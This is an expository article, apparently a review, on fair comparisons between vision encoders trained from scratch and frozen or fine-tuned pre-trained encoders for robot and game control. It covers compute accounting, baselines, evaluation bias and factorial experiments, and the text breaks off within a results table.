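# Fair comparison of learning from scratch with frozen pre-trained models: compute cost, random seeds, sample efficiency and robustness

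## The two approaches and what a fair comparison holds equal

In visuomotor learning, an agent, such as a robot arm or a program that plays a video game, learns to choose its actions from camera images. The agent has to extract from each image what matters for the task, such as where a cup stands or how far away the next car is, and then decide what to do. Engineers can train a neural network to do both from random starting weights, using the task alone. Or they can take a vision network already trained on a large collection of photographs or videos, keep it fixed, and train only the part that decides. Published comparisons disagree about which works better. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) found a small network trained from scratch competitive with three well-known pre-trained ones, while *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*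 (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) called pre-trained starting weights "decisive" for the robot it studied. Both findings can be true because the two studies held different things equal.

### Agents that act from images

The agent's network has two parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers (features), and a policy head turns the features into an action. Together they form the policy, the rule that maps an image to an action. One of the from-scratch encoders that Hansen and colleagues used has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. Each layer halves the height and width, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 7-by-7 grid with 32 numbers at each position, or 1,568 features. The policy head that follows has three layers of 256 units and a last layer with one output per dimension of the action. The task of picking up an object with their physical robot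 arm uses four outputs, which control the arm's position and gripper.

In reinforcement learning the agent tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights so as to collect more of it. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The return is the total reward in one episode, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. Which of the two researchers report depends on the task. In Finger Spin, a simulated exercise, a mechanical finger keeps a loose body turning and earns one point for every time step in which it spins. Nothing is ever finished there, so only the return makes sense. Lifting an object either happens or does not. Returns also come on different scales, and Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put them on a common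 one:

$$G_{norm} = \frac{G_a - G_r}{G_m - G_r}$$

Here $G_a$ is the agent's average return, $G_r$ is that of an agent acting at random, and $G_m$ is the theoretical maximum. A score of zero means the agent does no better than chance, and scores can be negative.

Model-free reinforcement learning improves the policy from reward without predicting what the environment will do. Model-based reinforcement learning also trains a model to predict the next state and the reward, and the policy can then train on those predictions. DreamerV3, which Jones and colleagues modified, is model-based. Its encoder is part of the predictive model, so a trainable encoder learns partly from reconstructing images. Behaviour cloning needs no reward because the network learns to copy recorded demonstrations, which pair images with the actions an expert took. Hansen and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per simulated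 task and 10 or 20 per task on the physical robot.

A training seed fixes the randomness of one complete training run, so each new training seed requires a new run. An evaluation seed fixes the randomness of the test episodes for a trained policy. Chen and colleagues report one training seed, 42, and 50 test episodes per task on their main benchmark. Jones and colleagues trained every configuration with three seeds and, on one of their two tasks, tested each policy on the same 200 episodes. Extra test episodes measure one trained policy's performance more precisely, but they don't show how another training run would turn out.

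The asymptotic score is the return or success rate at the end of a long training run. Sample efficiency is how much task data a method needs to reach a given score, measured in environment steps or demonstrations. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest amount of data that reaches a target return within a set compute limit. Jones and colleagues count the steps until a run reaches 90% of its own best return, which separates speed from final level but gives weaker runs a lower target.

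### Three regimes and what each has already used

*Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (Arnold and Sha, 2023) distinguishes three ways of obtaining an encoder. An encoder learned from scratch starts with random weights and trains on the task. A frozen encoder keeps its pre-trained weights, so only the rest of the agent learns. A fine-tuned encoder starts from the same pre-trained weights and keeps learning on the task. Jones and colleagues also tried partial fine-tuning, which updates only the last quarter of the layers.

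In practice, fine-tuning can be almost the same as freezing. When Arnold and Sha searched for the best learning rate for fine-tuning on indoor navigation, they ended up with the smallest value in the grid, one millionth, and the encoder's weights hardly changed. A result labelled "fine-tuned" may therefore come from a network that was effectively frozen. Freezing takes less compute, but according to *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026), fine-tuning is more typical in robot learning.

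A from-scratch encoder has used no images or computing time before it starts training on the task, but its design draws on earlier work. Hansen and colleagues took their encoder architectures, and the technique of randomly shifting training images by a few pixels, from earlier reinforcement learning research, where others had already done the trial and error.

A pre-trained encoder has already had far more training. Of the three that Hansen and colleagues tested, PVR was trained on ImageNet, a standard research collection of photographs; MVP on 700,000 video frames of people interacting with objects; and R3M on 3,500 hours of human video. Other encoders use much more data. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) puts CLIP's training at 12.8 billion samples, or about 32 passes over its data, and 73,728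 hours on V100 graphics processors.

Those hours cover a single successful run, but developers also run many trials to find a recipe that works. Three papers give estimates for the whole project: *DINOv2* (2023), its successor *DINOv3* (2025), and *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025), which describes the CAPI encoder.

| Encoder | One pre-training run (GPU-hours) | Whole project (GPU-hours) | Project divided by run |
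|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest model | 22,016 (A100) | about 4.8 million | about 220 |
| CAPI, ViT-L | 5,763 (A100) | 3.75 million | about 650 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 61,440 (H100) | about 9 million | about 150 |

The processors differ in speed, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Within each row, the run that produced the published weights accounts for less than one percent of the computing. Much of the rest is tuning in a broad sense, although none of it was for a particular robot task. Small encoders depend on this computing too. A robot that uses the 21-million-parameter DINOv2 also relies on the run that trained the largest DINOv2, because the smaller models were made by distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

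Whether to count any of the pre-training compute towards the robot's total is an accounting choice. Hansen and colleagues leave it out as a "one-time cost", while *DINOv2 Meets Text* recommends spreading it over all later uses of the encoder. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), on recognising British wildlife in camera-trap pictures, reports that adapting a DINOv2 encoder took 44 minutes and 0.19 kilowatt-hours of processor energy. It states that this figure excludes pre-training, which the encoder's developers had already done. One pre-training run of DINOv2's largest model takes 9.7 megawatt-hours, around 50,000 times as much.

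### What "equal" can mean

A comparison can hold any of seven quantities equal between the two methods: the amount of task data, the number of weight updates, total compute (usually in FLOPs, a count of arithmetic operations), wall-clock time, the number of parameters, image resolution and tuning effort. Because these quantities depend on one another, it can hold all seven equal only if the two agents are nearly identical.

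In the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that Rybkin and colleagues studied, total compute grows in proportion to model size, batch size, the number of updates per unit of data, and the amount of data. If one network is four times the size of another and everything else matches, it uses four times the compute, so equalising compute means cutting the larger network's updates or its data. Data and updates can also substitute for each other. Rybkin and colleagues found that an agent that makes more updates per environment step reaches the same return in fewer steps but uses more compute. Comparing two agents at the same number of steps is therefore fair only if the number of updates per step suits both.

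Parameter counts are a less reliable basis for comparison than they seem. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed that parameters, FLOPs and measured speed can rank the same models in opposite orders, and they question the common practice of treating a comparison as fair because the parameter counts match. In the study by Hansen and colleagues, the ranking depends on which parameters are counted. The five-layer encoder has about 38,000 weights, going by the printed layer sizes, while each pre-trained encoder has roughly 22 million, nearly 600 times as many. The order reverses if only trainable weights are counted, as in many papers, because a frozen encoder has none.

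Larger inputs, such as higher-resolution images, require more computation without changing a network's parameter count, as *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out. In one experiment, Hansen and colleagues gave the from-scratch agent images of 84 by 84 pixels and enlarged the same images to 224 by 224 for the pre-trained encoders. Both sides had the same visual information, but the pre-trained encoders had to process about seven times as many pixels.

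Whether two networks have trained on the same amount of data depends on whether one counts images, objects or pixels. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) studied object detection, which means finding and outlining objects in photographs. In one comparison, a from-scratch network made 72 passes over the task's images, while a pre-trained network made 24, after 100 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images. In total, the pre-trained network processed about 131 million images and the from-scratch network 8.5 million, a ratio of fifteen. The ratio falls to about two and a half if one counts objects, because a detection photograph contains about seven of them. The totals are nearly equal in pixels, at 9.5 and 9.1 trillion, because detection photographs are much larger. The from-scratch network caught up under this schedule, and He and colleagues warned that giving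 both networks the same short schedule on the target task can hide what training from scratch can achieve.

The experiment by Jones and colleagues has several of these mismatches at once. Their from-scratch encoder has 5.1 million parameters and takes images of 128 by 128 pixels. The pre-trained encoders have 21 million (DINOv2) and 88 million (CLIP) and take images of 224 by 224, about three times as many pixels. The from-scratch encoder is a convolutional network, while the other two are transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, which divides evenly into 224 but not into 128. The experiment does hold equal the rest of the agent, the number of environment steps, and the size of the representation that the encoder's output feeds into. But when the pre-trained agents cope better with a changed scene, the cause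 could be pre-training, size, resolution or the type of network.

Jones and colleagues concede the point about size, writing that without pre-training their own models it "is a variable that we cannot control". They add that an earlier study gave no sign that larger encoders do better. This is only partly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, that study used milder changes of scene. They could have partly addressed the problem without any pre-training by training the 21-million-parameter transformer from random weights at 224 pixels. However, transformers tend to need more data than convolutional networks, so this agent might well have done worse than the small network it replaced, and few engineers would choose it. Whether that makes it a bad baseline depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

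### The practitioner's question and the causal question

A comparison meant to help someone choose a method for a robot they must build this month should match the demonstrations or robot time, the hours on the available processors, and the days spent on tuning. If the robot must react quickly, it should also match the time to process one image. Everything else may differ, including model size and image resolution, so a large downloadable encoder that needs large images should be compared with the best from-scratch recipe available, whatever its size. The comparison needs to count pre-training only when suitable weights do not already exist. DINOv3, for example, describes a separate model pre-trained on 493 million satellite images, and an engineer in a field without such a model would have to include a similar run in the comparison.

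A researcher may instead ask whether pre-training itself causes an improvement. The comparison should then change only the starting weights and keep the architecture, resolution, policy head and task data the same. The usual comparison between learning from scratch and a frozen encoder does not do this, even when the architectures match, because the two encoders differ both in their starting weights and in whether training on the task updates them. Adding a fine-tuned encoder with the same architecture separates these two differences. It differs from the from-scratch encoder only in its starting weights, and from the frozen encoder only in whether training on the task updates them.

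Chen and colleagues object that published robot policies differ in architecture, scale and pre-training all at once, so nobody can attribute success to any one of them. Their experiment keeps the part that generates actions fixed and compares two encoders of almost equal size, a transformer with 22.1 million parameters and a convolutional network with 21.5 million. Each encoder is tested with both random and pre-trained starting weights. A separate test freezes the transformer and changes nothing else. The transformer's pre-trained weights come from DINOv2 and the convolutional network's from labelled ImageNet pictures, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment cannot show whether the transformer needs DINOv2's kind of pre-training or would gain from any kind. They also used only one training seed, so a small difference between two variants could be due to chance.

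Tuning complicates the comparison under either question. A learning rate shared by every regime may suit one starting point and work badly for another. Arnold and Sha therefore tuned the encoder's settings separately for the from-scratch and fine-tuned regimes. By contrast, He and colleagues trained from scratch with settings that others had optimised for fine-tuning. This put the from-scratch networks at a disadvantage, so their catching up counts for more. If they had fallen behind, it would have been unclear whether the random weights or the borrowed settings were the cause.

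Many studies show which of two systems performs better without showing why. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) compares a network trained from scratch with a pre-trained network of a different design and finds the pre-trained one nearly twelve percentage points more accurate on validation images. It calls the result consistent with a practical advantage for pre-training but notes that the comparison does not isolate which design choice made the difference. This limitation doesn't matter to someone who only has to choose between those two systems.

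### From a method to a paradigm

An experiment can compare only particular networks, though titles and abstracts often refer to "pre-training" and "learning from scratch" in general. "Comparing two *paradigms* fairly is difficult", Hansen and colleagues write, and they narrow their study to representative methods. They compare a shallow convolutional network, trained from scratch with data augmentation (random alteration of the training images), with three frozen pre-trained models, PVR, MVP and R3M. They kept the settings from earlier studies to test the pre-trained encoders under the conditions their developers had chosen.

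Such a study supports conclusions about the methods and tasks it tests. It can also refute a general claim, since one counterexample is enough. The PVR paper compared its encoder with a from-scratch network that used no data augmentation. Hansen and colleagues reused that baseline for behaviour cloning, adding only random shifts. If such a small change closes the gap, the original gap showed an advantage over a weak baseline, not over learning from scratch in general. But if three frozen encoders fail to beat a good baseline, a fourth might still beat it, and so might the same three after fine-tuning.

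Pre-trained encoders differ a lot, so if one loses to a model trained from scratch on one benchmark, that is weak evidence against the others. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* compared a range of encoders in four simulated domains and found no single best one. Researchers also don't choose encoders at random. Jones and colleagues chose DINOv2 and CLIP because both had worked in earlier robot studies and fitted the DreamerV3 software, and they used the smallest available versions to save memory. These reasons are sensible, but they make the pair a convenience sample. To compare the two approaches in general, a study would need to test several encoders and several from-scratch recipes, and report the spread among them as well as the average.

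The models chosen to represent each approach also go out of date. Hansen and colleagues noted that newer MVP models had come out during their work and would probably perform better, though they did not expect their main conclusions to change. DINOv2 followed in 2023 and DINOv3 in 2025, so "frozen pre-trained encoders" now refers to a different set of networks from the one they tested.

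## Head-to-head experiments on final score

Three papers from March 2022 introduced PVR, MVP and R3M, the encoders that Hansen and colleagues later tested. Each paper reported that a frozen encoder beat training from scratch. Their from-scratch baselines differed a lot, and none combined a small convolutional network with randomly shifted training images, which was by then a standard method in reinforcement learning from images.

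### The 2022 claims and their baselines

In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) used behaviour cloning in four simulated domains: indoor navigation, a dexterous robot hand (Adroit), a robot arm in a kitchen, and locomotion and control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite (DMControl). Their from-scratch baseline was a small convolutional network, with five layers for navigation and four elsewhere, trained together with the policy head. Every off-the-shelf encoder they tried scored higher than this baseline over five training seeds. They restricted the claim to small datasets, although the navigation dataset held 50,000 demonstrations.

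In another experiment, they pre-trained the same encoder with different kinds of data augmentation, and random cropping alone gave the best results on average. They suggested that crops teach a network to attend to where objects are relative to the agent instead of where they fall in the image. The from-scratch baseline trained without any such augmentation, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

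In *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) trained policies with PPO, a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm, on eight simulated robot-arm tasks called PixMC. Their main result is that MVP, their frozen pre-trained encoder, raised success rates by up to 80 percentage points over another frozen encoder, a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. They tested training from scratch in a smaller experiment on one task, picking up an object with a Franka robot arm. They gave MVP's transformer random weights and trained it together with the policy. Training was unstable, so they lowered the learning rate until it ran to the end, but all three runs finished with zero success.

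Three more runs started from MVP's pre-trained weights, left the encoder trainable, and also finished at zero. Since good starting weights did not help, the failure probably comes from the difficulty of training a large transformer with PPO, which makes it poor evidence about learning from scratch in general. Xiao and colleagues also compared MVP with CURL and RAD, two methods that train the encoder on augmented images from the task, but they replaced the methods' original small convolutional networks with the same transformer. MVP did better after an equal number of environment steps. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that training on the task's own images might do better with enough data.

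*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) tested its pre-trained model with behaviour cloning on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. R3M succeeded in about 62% of episodes on average, more than 20 percentage points above training from scratch. The baseline used the same architecture as R3M, a ResNet-50, but started from random weights and was trained in full on the demonstrations. Matching the architecture makes this the best of the three designs for testing whether pre-training helps. It also makes the baseline weak for anyone choosing a method, because in the smallest kitchen datasets, with five demonstrations of 50 steps each, a 50-layer network had to learn visual features from 250 images.

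### What a stronger baseline changed

Hansen and colleagues repeated much of this work with a better from-scratch baseline. They tested 17 tasks: two with the Adroit hand, five from DMControl, the eight PixMC tasks and two on a physical robot arm. They used behaviour cloning for Adroit, DMControl and the physical arm, and PPO for PixMC. They also ran DMControl with DrQ-v2, an off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, which reuses experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. The main simulated results are averages over five training seeds, and the physical results are averages over two. The PVR team supplied its original demonstrations, and Aravind Rajeswaran co-authored PVR, R3M and this study, so the disagreement with the earlier results is unlikely to come from careless replication.

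For behaviour cloning, Hansen and colleagues added random shifts to the PVR paper's baseline. These move each training image by up to 12 pixels out of 256, so the network sees each demonstration in many slightly different positions and finds it harder to memorise exact pixels. The table gives their simulated scores with the printed margins. Adroit scores are success rates in percent and DMControl scores are returns.

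| Task | From scratch, no shifts | From scratch, with shifts | Best of PVR, MVP and R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit: Pen | 22.0 ± 4.0 | 74.8 ± 5.0 | 81.3 ± 4.0 |
| Adroit: Relocate | 16.9 ± 3.5 | 51.4 ± 7.7 | 47.5 ± 2.6 |
| DMControl: Finger Spin | 647.6 ± 6.9 | 661.4 ± 22.6 | 698.5 ± 8.4 |
| DMControl: Reacher Easy | 261.3 ± 27.6 | 657.4 ± 44.3 | 615 ± 27.0 |
| DMControl: Cheetah Run | 469.8 ± 30.0 | 448.9 ± 56.4 | 557.6 ± 18.4 |
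| DMControl: Walker Stand | 699.0 ± 65.0 | 875.5 ± 20.4 | 818.2 ± 19.4 |
| DMControl: Walker Walk | 699.4 ± 15.2 | 791.6 ± 17.8 | 788.0 ± 10.2 |

The from-scratch network trails the frozen encoders on all seven tasks without shifts and leads on four with them, although its lead on Walker Walk is far smaller than the error margins. Shifts raise its average return over the five DMControl tasks from 555 to 687, against 695 for the best frozen encoders, but slightly lower its score on Cheetah Run. Hansen and colleagues mostly call their baseline "competitive", which fits these numbers. They also write once, in their discussion, that learning from scratch "consistently outperforms" frozen encoders, which the table does not support.

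Averaged over the two Adroit tasks, R3M reaches 64.0% success, PVR 52.9% and MVP 44.0%. The from-scratch network reaches 19.4% without shifts and 63.1% with them. All three frozen encoders easily beat the from-scratch network without shifts, as the 2022 papers suggest. With shifts, the from-scratch network beats PVR by ten percentage points and MVP by nineteen, and is about level with R3M. R3M and MVP differ by twenty points, so two papers that each tested only one of them would reach different conclusions from the same tasks and baseline.

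On PixMC, Hansen and colleagues replaced the from-scratch transformer with a six-layer convolutional network. This brought the from-scratch agent to about the level of the frozen encoders on most of the eight tasks, and random shifts were unnecessary. DrQ-v2 already uses a small convolutional encoder and random shifts, so they left its from-scratch version unchanged. For the comparison, they replaced the trainable encoder with frozen ones and turned off the shifts. Learning from scratch was again competitive. The setup needed for a strong from-scratch baseline therefore depended on the learning method.

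### Choices that tilt the table

Several decisions about what to run and report can change a final score by more than the differences between approaches in the table. These decisions do not all favour the same approach.

The right-hand column takes the highest of three scores for each task. This favours the frozen encoders, even if all three are equally good. Suppose each has the true score $\mu$ and each measured score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. One of the three will usually have been lucky, and taking the maximum selects the lucky one. The expected result is

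$$E[\max(X_1, X_2, X_3)] = \mu + \frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma \approx \mu + 0.85\,\sigma$$

With an error of four percentage points, the reported score would be 3.4 points too high on average. This bias grows with the number of candidates and reaches about 1.7 standard deviations for fourteen. It shrinks when one candidate is clearly ahead, because random variation then rarely changes which candidate scores highest. The bias can't have mattered much on Adroit, where the per-task winners average 64.4% and R3M alone scores 64.0%.

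Even with perfect measurements, the column shows the scores an engineer would get by trying all three encoders on every task and keeping the best. Someone who commits to one encoder in advance should expect lower scores. Hansen and colleagues were arguing for the from-scratch baseline, so reporting the best frozen encoder worked against their conclusion and makes it more credible. It also makes the best frozen encoder's 6.5-point lead on Pen weaker evidence for freezing than it looks.

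The behaviour-cloning scores also come from the best tests in each run. Following Parisi and colleagues, the researchers tested each policy every two epochs (an epoch is one pass over the demonstrations) for 100 epochs and averaged the three best of the 50 results. Each test in the original protocol had 100 episodes. Parisi and colleagues wanted to give every encoder enough time to learn, but choosing the best results also lets chance raise the scores. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout, a test of 100 episodes would have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the three best of 50 independent tests would average between nine and ten points above the true rate. Nair and colleagues reported the single best of 20 tests, which has a similar effect.

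Both sides get this bonus, so it tilts the comparison only if one side's scores fluctuate more during training. The from-scratch side's scores probably do, because its features keep changing while the frozen ones don't. The table supports this indirectly. The from-scratch network with shifts has the wider margin in all seven rows, but the margins describe differences between runs, while the rule exploits differences within a run. The rule also depends on a simulator that can run many episodes quickly. At 100 episodes per test, it takes 5,000 episodes for each training run, which nobody would carry out on a physical robot. The PVR paper made an exception for navigation, where it averaged over the last six policy updates without selecting among them.

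Inherited settings can favour either side. Hansen and colleagues kept the PVR paper's settings for behaviour cloning and the MVP paper's settings for PPO, both of which suited the frozen encoders. The DrQ-v2 settings they kept suited learning from scratch, because its developers had designed and tuned it around a small trainable encoder. The from-scratch result with DrQ-v2 is therefore weaker evidence.

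The choice of camera also affects the comparison. The PVR paper used one distant view of the Adroit hand. Hansen and colleagues added a nearer view and averaged results over the two to make them more reliable. They found that the from-scratch network benefits more from the near view and the frozen encoders more from the far one, so the average favours learning from scratch more than the original experiment did. They also list Reacher Easy among the DMControl tasks where the PVR paper lists Reacher-Hard, so their Reacher result is not a replication of the earlier one.

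### Rankings that depend on the learning method

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*, found that the ranking of frozen encoders changes between settings. Comparing only the best one with learning from scratch is therefore not enough. They compared 14 frozen encoders with one another on 21 simulated manipulation tasks, using three ways to learn the policy: behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning with DrQ-v2, and what they call a visual reward function. In the third, the agent has one demonstration and earns more reward the more closely its own images match the demonstration's. The encoder's features define the match, so the encoder supplies part of the goal as well as the input.

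R3M came first in behaviour cloning over all 21 tasks, but with visual rewards it succeeded about 25% of the time and finished second to last. An encoder pre-trained with MAE, the method behind MVP, scored close to zero with visual rewards in all three simulated environments. MAE hides most of an image and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden part. Hu and colleagues found that the encoder's features barely reflected how far a task had progressed, so the reward gave the agent almost no guidance.

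In reinforcement learning, the encoders' ranking changed even between sets of tasks. Of two collections of robot-arm tasks, CLIP did very well on Meta-World but came last on Robosuite. Chance may explain part of this, since repeating the Meta-World experiment with six new training seeds moved R3M's score by about 25 percentage points. Small changes to the learning rate or the amount of stored experience also altered results considerably, yet every encoder used the same hyperparameters. Chance is a less likely explanation for R3M's fall from first place to second to last, because the visual-reward results were much more stable. The choice of learning method therefore partly determines whether learning from scratch is compared with a strong or a weak pre-trained model.

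*Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) widened the range of tasks instead. Its benchmark, CortexBench, has 17 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, from finger movements to finding objects in scanned houses. The paper also introduced a new encoder, VC-1, trained on 5.6 million images taken mostly from first-person video. The from-scratch baseline was a transformer with 86 million parameters, trained separately on each task. The table shows success rates in percent, except for DMControl, where the scores are rescaled returns. The MVP model in the table is a later and larger version than the one in the 2022 paper.

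| Benchmark | From scratch | R3M | CLIP | MVP (large) | VC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit | 44.0 | 73.3 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 59.3 |
| MetaWorld | 49.9 | 96.0 | 75.5 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| DMControl | 43.5 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| TriFinger | 56.1 | 69.2 | 62.0 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| ObjectNav | 28.5 | 22.7 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| ImageNav | 62.5 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| Mobile Pick | 47.6 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 65.4 | 63.2 |
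| Mean | 47.4 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 67.5 | 68.7 |

VC-1 has the highest mean, but R3M and MVP each beat it on three benchmarks. R3M's results against learning from scratch are just as uneven. It leads by 46 percentage points on MetaWorld and trails by 32 on ImageNav, where the agent must find the place shown in a photograph. On ImageNav it even scores below a frozen transformer with random weights, which reaches 42.1%. A study that tested R3M only on table-top manipulation would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about pre-training from one that tested it only on navigation, even if both reported their results correctly.

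R3M loses to learning from scratch on ObjectNav, ImageNav and Mobile Pick. Its developers built it for manipulation, so it may not suit navigation. The amount of training data could also explain the losses. These three benchmarks have large-scale training, while the other four provide only a modest set of demonstrations, and more task data should help a trainable encoder most. The table can't separate the two explanations, because the kind of task and the amount of data change together.

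VC-1 beats the from-scratch transformer on every benchmark, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that encoders pre-trained on outside data can outperform training on the task itself. Their baseline limits this conclusion, because a large transformer is a poor choice for learning from a small set of demonstrations. The work of Hansen and colleagues suggests that a small convolutional network trained with shifted images would have scored higher on Adroit and DMControl. VC-1 is also larger than the baseline, with 307 million parameters. The from-scratch figures are inconsistent within the paper. The mean is 47.4 in the table above, but the text uses 49.1 to calculate VC-1's lead of 19.6 points, and a second table lists 34.2 instead of 43.5 for DMControl. These discrepancies are too small to reverse the result.

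Another limit of final scores is that some benchmarks leave little room for any encoder to show an advantage. In TriFinger, a three-fingered robot touches or pushes a cube. The transformer scores 56.1% when trained from scratch and 57.8% when frozen with random weights. Most of that score evidently doesn't require learned vision, perhaps because the policy also receives the robot's joint positions.

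### One win for each side

Williams and Polydoros (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, made the direct comparison again with newer methods. For learning from scratch they used DrM, a descendant of DrQ-v2 that also trains a small convolutional encoder. DrM tracks how many units in the network have become almost inactive and disturbs the weights when there are too many. For the pre-trained versions, they replaced DrM's encoder with one of three frozen ones: a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, DINOv2, or VC-1. They tested two Meta-World tasks with five training seeds each. In Push, a robot arm moves a small puck to within 5 centimetres of a target, and in Drawer-Open it pulls a drawer open by the handle.

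DrM trained from scratch did best on Push, closely followed by the frozen ResNet18, with DINOv2 and VC-1 far behind. On Drawer-Open, frozen DINOv2 beat both DrM and the ResNet18. Williams and Polydoros conclude that the better approach depends on the task, and suggest that pre-trained encoders work better when objects are large and easy to distinguish.

On Push, the frozen ResNet18 nearly tied with DrM, so the result does not really separate frozen encoders from trainable ones. Both are convolutional networks that output a grid of features, which preserves where things are in the image. The two transformers output a single vector of 768 numbers for the whole image, and the position of a small puck could easily get lost in it. Processing the grid takes a large trainable layer, so the agent with the frozen ResNet18 has 107 million trainable parameters, against 16 million for the agent trained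 from scratch and under 5 million for the one with DINOv2.

On Drawer-Open, DINOv2 also received larger images (224 by 224 pixels) than the convolutional networks (112 by 112), because storing larger images for a trainable encoder takes too much memory. Higher resolution had helped the transformers only slightly on Push, but it might matter more for a drawer handle. All the agents used DrM's default hyperparameters, which favours learning from scratch. But the frozen models benefited from some tuning on Push, one of the two test tasks, because Williams and Polydoros switched off random shifts for the transformers after finding that DINOv2 did better there without them.

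The scores are noisy. Some of the runs with frozen transformers never learned Push, which pulls down their averages. The published curves have a shaded band of half a standard deviation on each side, whereas a 95% confidence interval for a mean of five runs would be roughly two and a half times as wide. On Drawer-Open, return and success rate also diverge, because some agents got stuck holding the handle without opening the drawer, which earned them reward for being close but did not count as success. Each approach won on one of the two tasks, which is good evidence that neither always wins but weak evidence about which kinds of tasks suit each approach.

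### Refuting a claim and explaining a result

A head-to-head experiment is well suited to testing a claim of superiority. When the from-scratch baseline uses random shifts, the Adroit scores refute the claim that any pre-trained encoder beats learning from scratch. This conclusion holds even without an explanation of why random shifts help, because both methods used the same demonstrations.

The reason for a win is harder to identify, because the improved baseline and PVR differ in starting weights, training and size, and only the baseline's encoder trained on shifted images of the robot hand. Hansen and colleagues suspect the cause is a gap between the real photographs used for pre-training and the simulated images of the tasks. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning, not from the frozen encoders' final scores, which would look much the same if frozen features instead lost the exact positions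 of small objects.

Hu and colleagues have some evidence for the explanation based on lost positions. They trained a single linear layer to predict object locations, joint positions and similar quantities from each encoder's features, then compared its error with the success of behaviour cloning in the simulated kitchen. The correlation was −0.78, so encoders whose features allowed more accurate predictions tended to produce better policies. With visual rewards, success was better predicted by how well the features sorted ImageNet pictures into categories by similarity, with a correlation of 0.91 among the encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. These results help explain why R3M can rank first under one learning method and second to last under another. But the encoders also differ in architecture, training data and training method, so the correlations do not establish which of these causes the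 difference.

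## Experiments that change one component at a time

On the Adroit tasks, frozen R3M reached 64% success, and a small network trained from scratch with random-shift augmentation reached 63%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the two encoders also differ in architecture and size, and only the one trained from scratch was updated during the task. The similar scores could mean that none of these differences matters, or that large effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

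*JEPA Dots* (2026) compares its own small robot policy with policies that use frozen video encoders. It acknowledges that the two also differ in training objective, image preprocessing and number of evaluations. Any difference in success could therefore come from any of these, from the choice of encoder, or from freezing it.

### Separating starting weights from later training

A factorial design tests every combination of the properties under study. An encoder can start with random or pre-trained weights and can be frozen or trained on the task, which gives four versions of the same encoder. Three are the from-scratch, frozen pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders. The fourth, a frozen encoder with random weights, is a control that shows how well the rest of the agent performs without learned vision. On the TriFinger cube tasks, this control performed as well as learning from scratch.

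If everything else is the same, the usual head-to-head result splits into two parts:

$$S_{frozen} - S_{scratch} = (S_{tuned} - S_{scratch}) - (S_{tuned} - S_{frozen})$$

Here $S$ is the score of each version. The first bracket is the gain from pre-trained starting weights when the encoder keeps learning, and the second is the loss from freezing the encoder. A study that tests only frozen and from-scratch encoders measures the left side but not the size of either bracket.

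### Five versions of one robot policy

Chen and colleagues measured both brackets with CoRP, a robot policy of 48.9 million parameters. Its standard encoder is the small DINOv2 transformer, which turns each camera image into 256 lists of features, one per image patch. A small attention layer, the resampler, condenses these into 48 lists. The instruction influences which visual details it keeps. The action generator then produces the next 12 movements from the condensed features, the instruction and the state of the arm.

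The researchers trained the policy with each encoder on all 40 tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with one robot arm, and tested it in 2,000 episodes. They kept the action generator's design and the training settings fixed. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks. In the Goal suite, all tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. Most tasks in the Long suite chain two steps. The table gives success rates in percent, but Chen and colleagues report only the average for the frozen encoder.

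| Encoder | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 84.4 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
| Transformer, DINOv2 weights, fine-tuned | 98.2 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| Transformer, DINOv2 weights, frozen | – | – | – | – | 77.2 |
| ResNet, random start | 91.2 | 97.8 | 72.8 | 66.6 | 82.1 |
| ResNet, ImageNet weights, fine-tuned | 85.4 | 98.8 | 37.0 | 76.8 | 74.5 |

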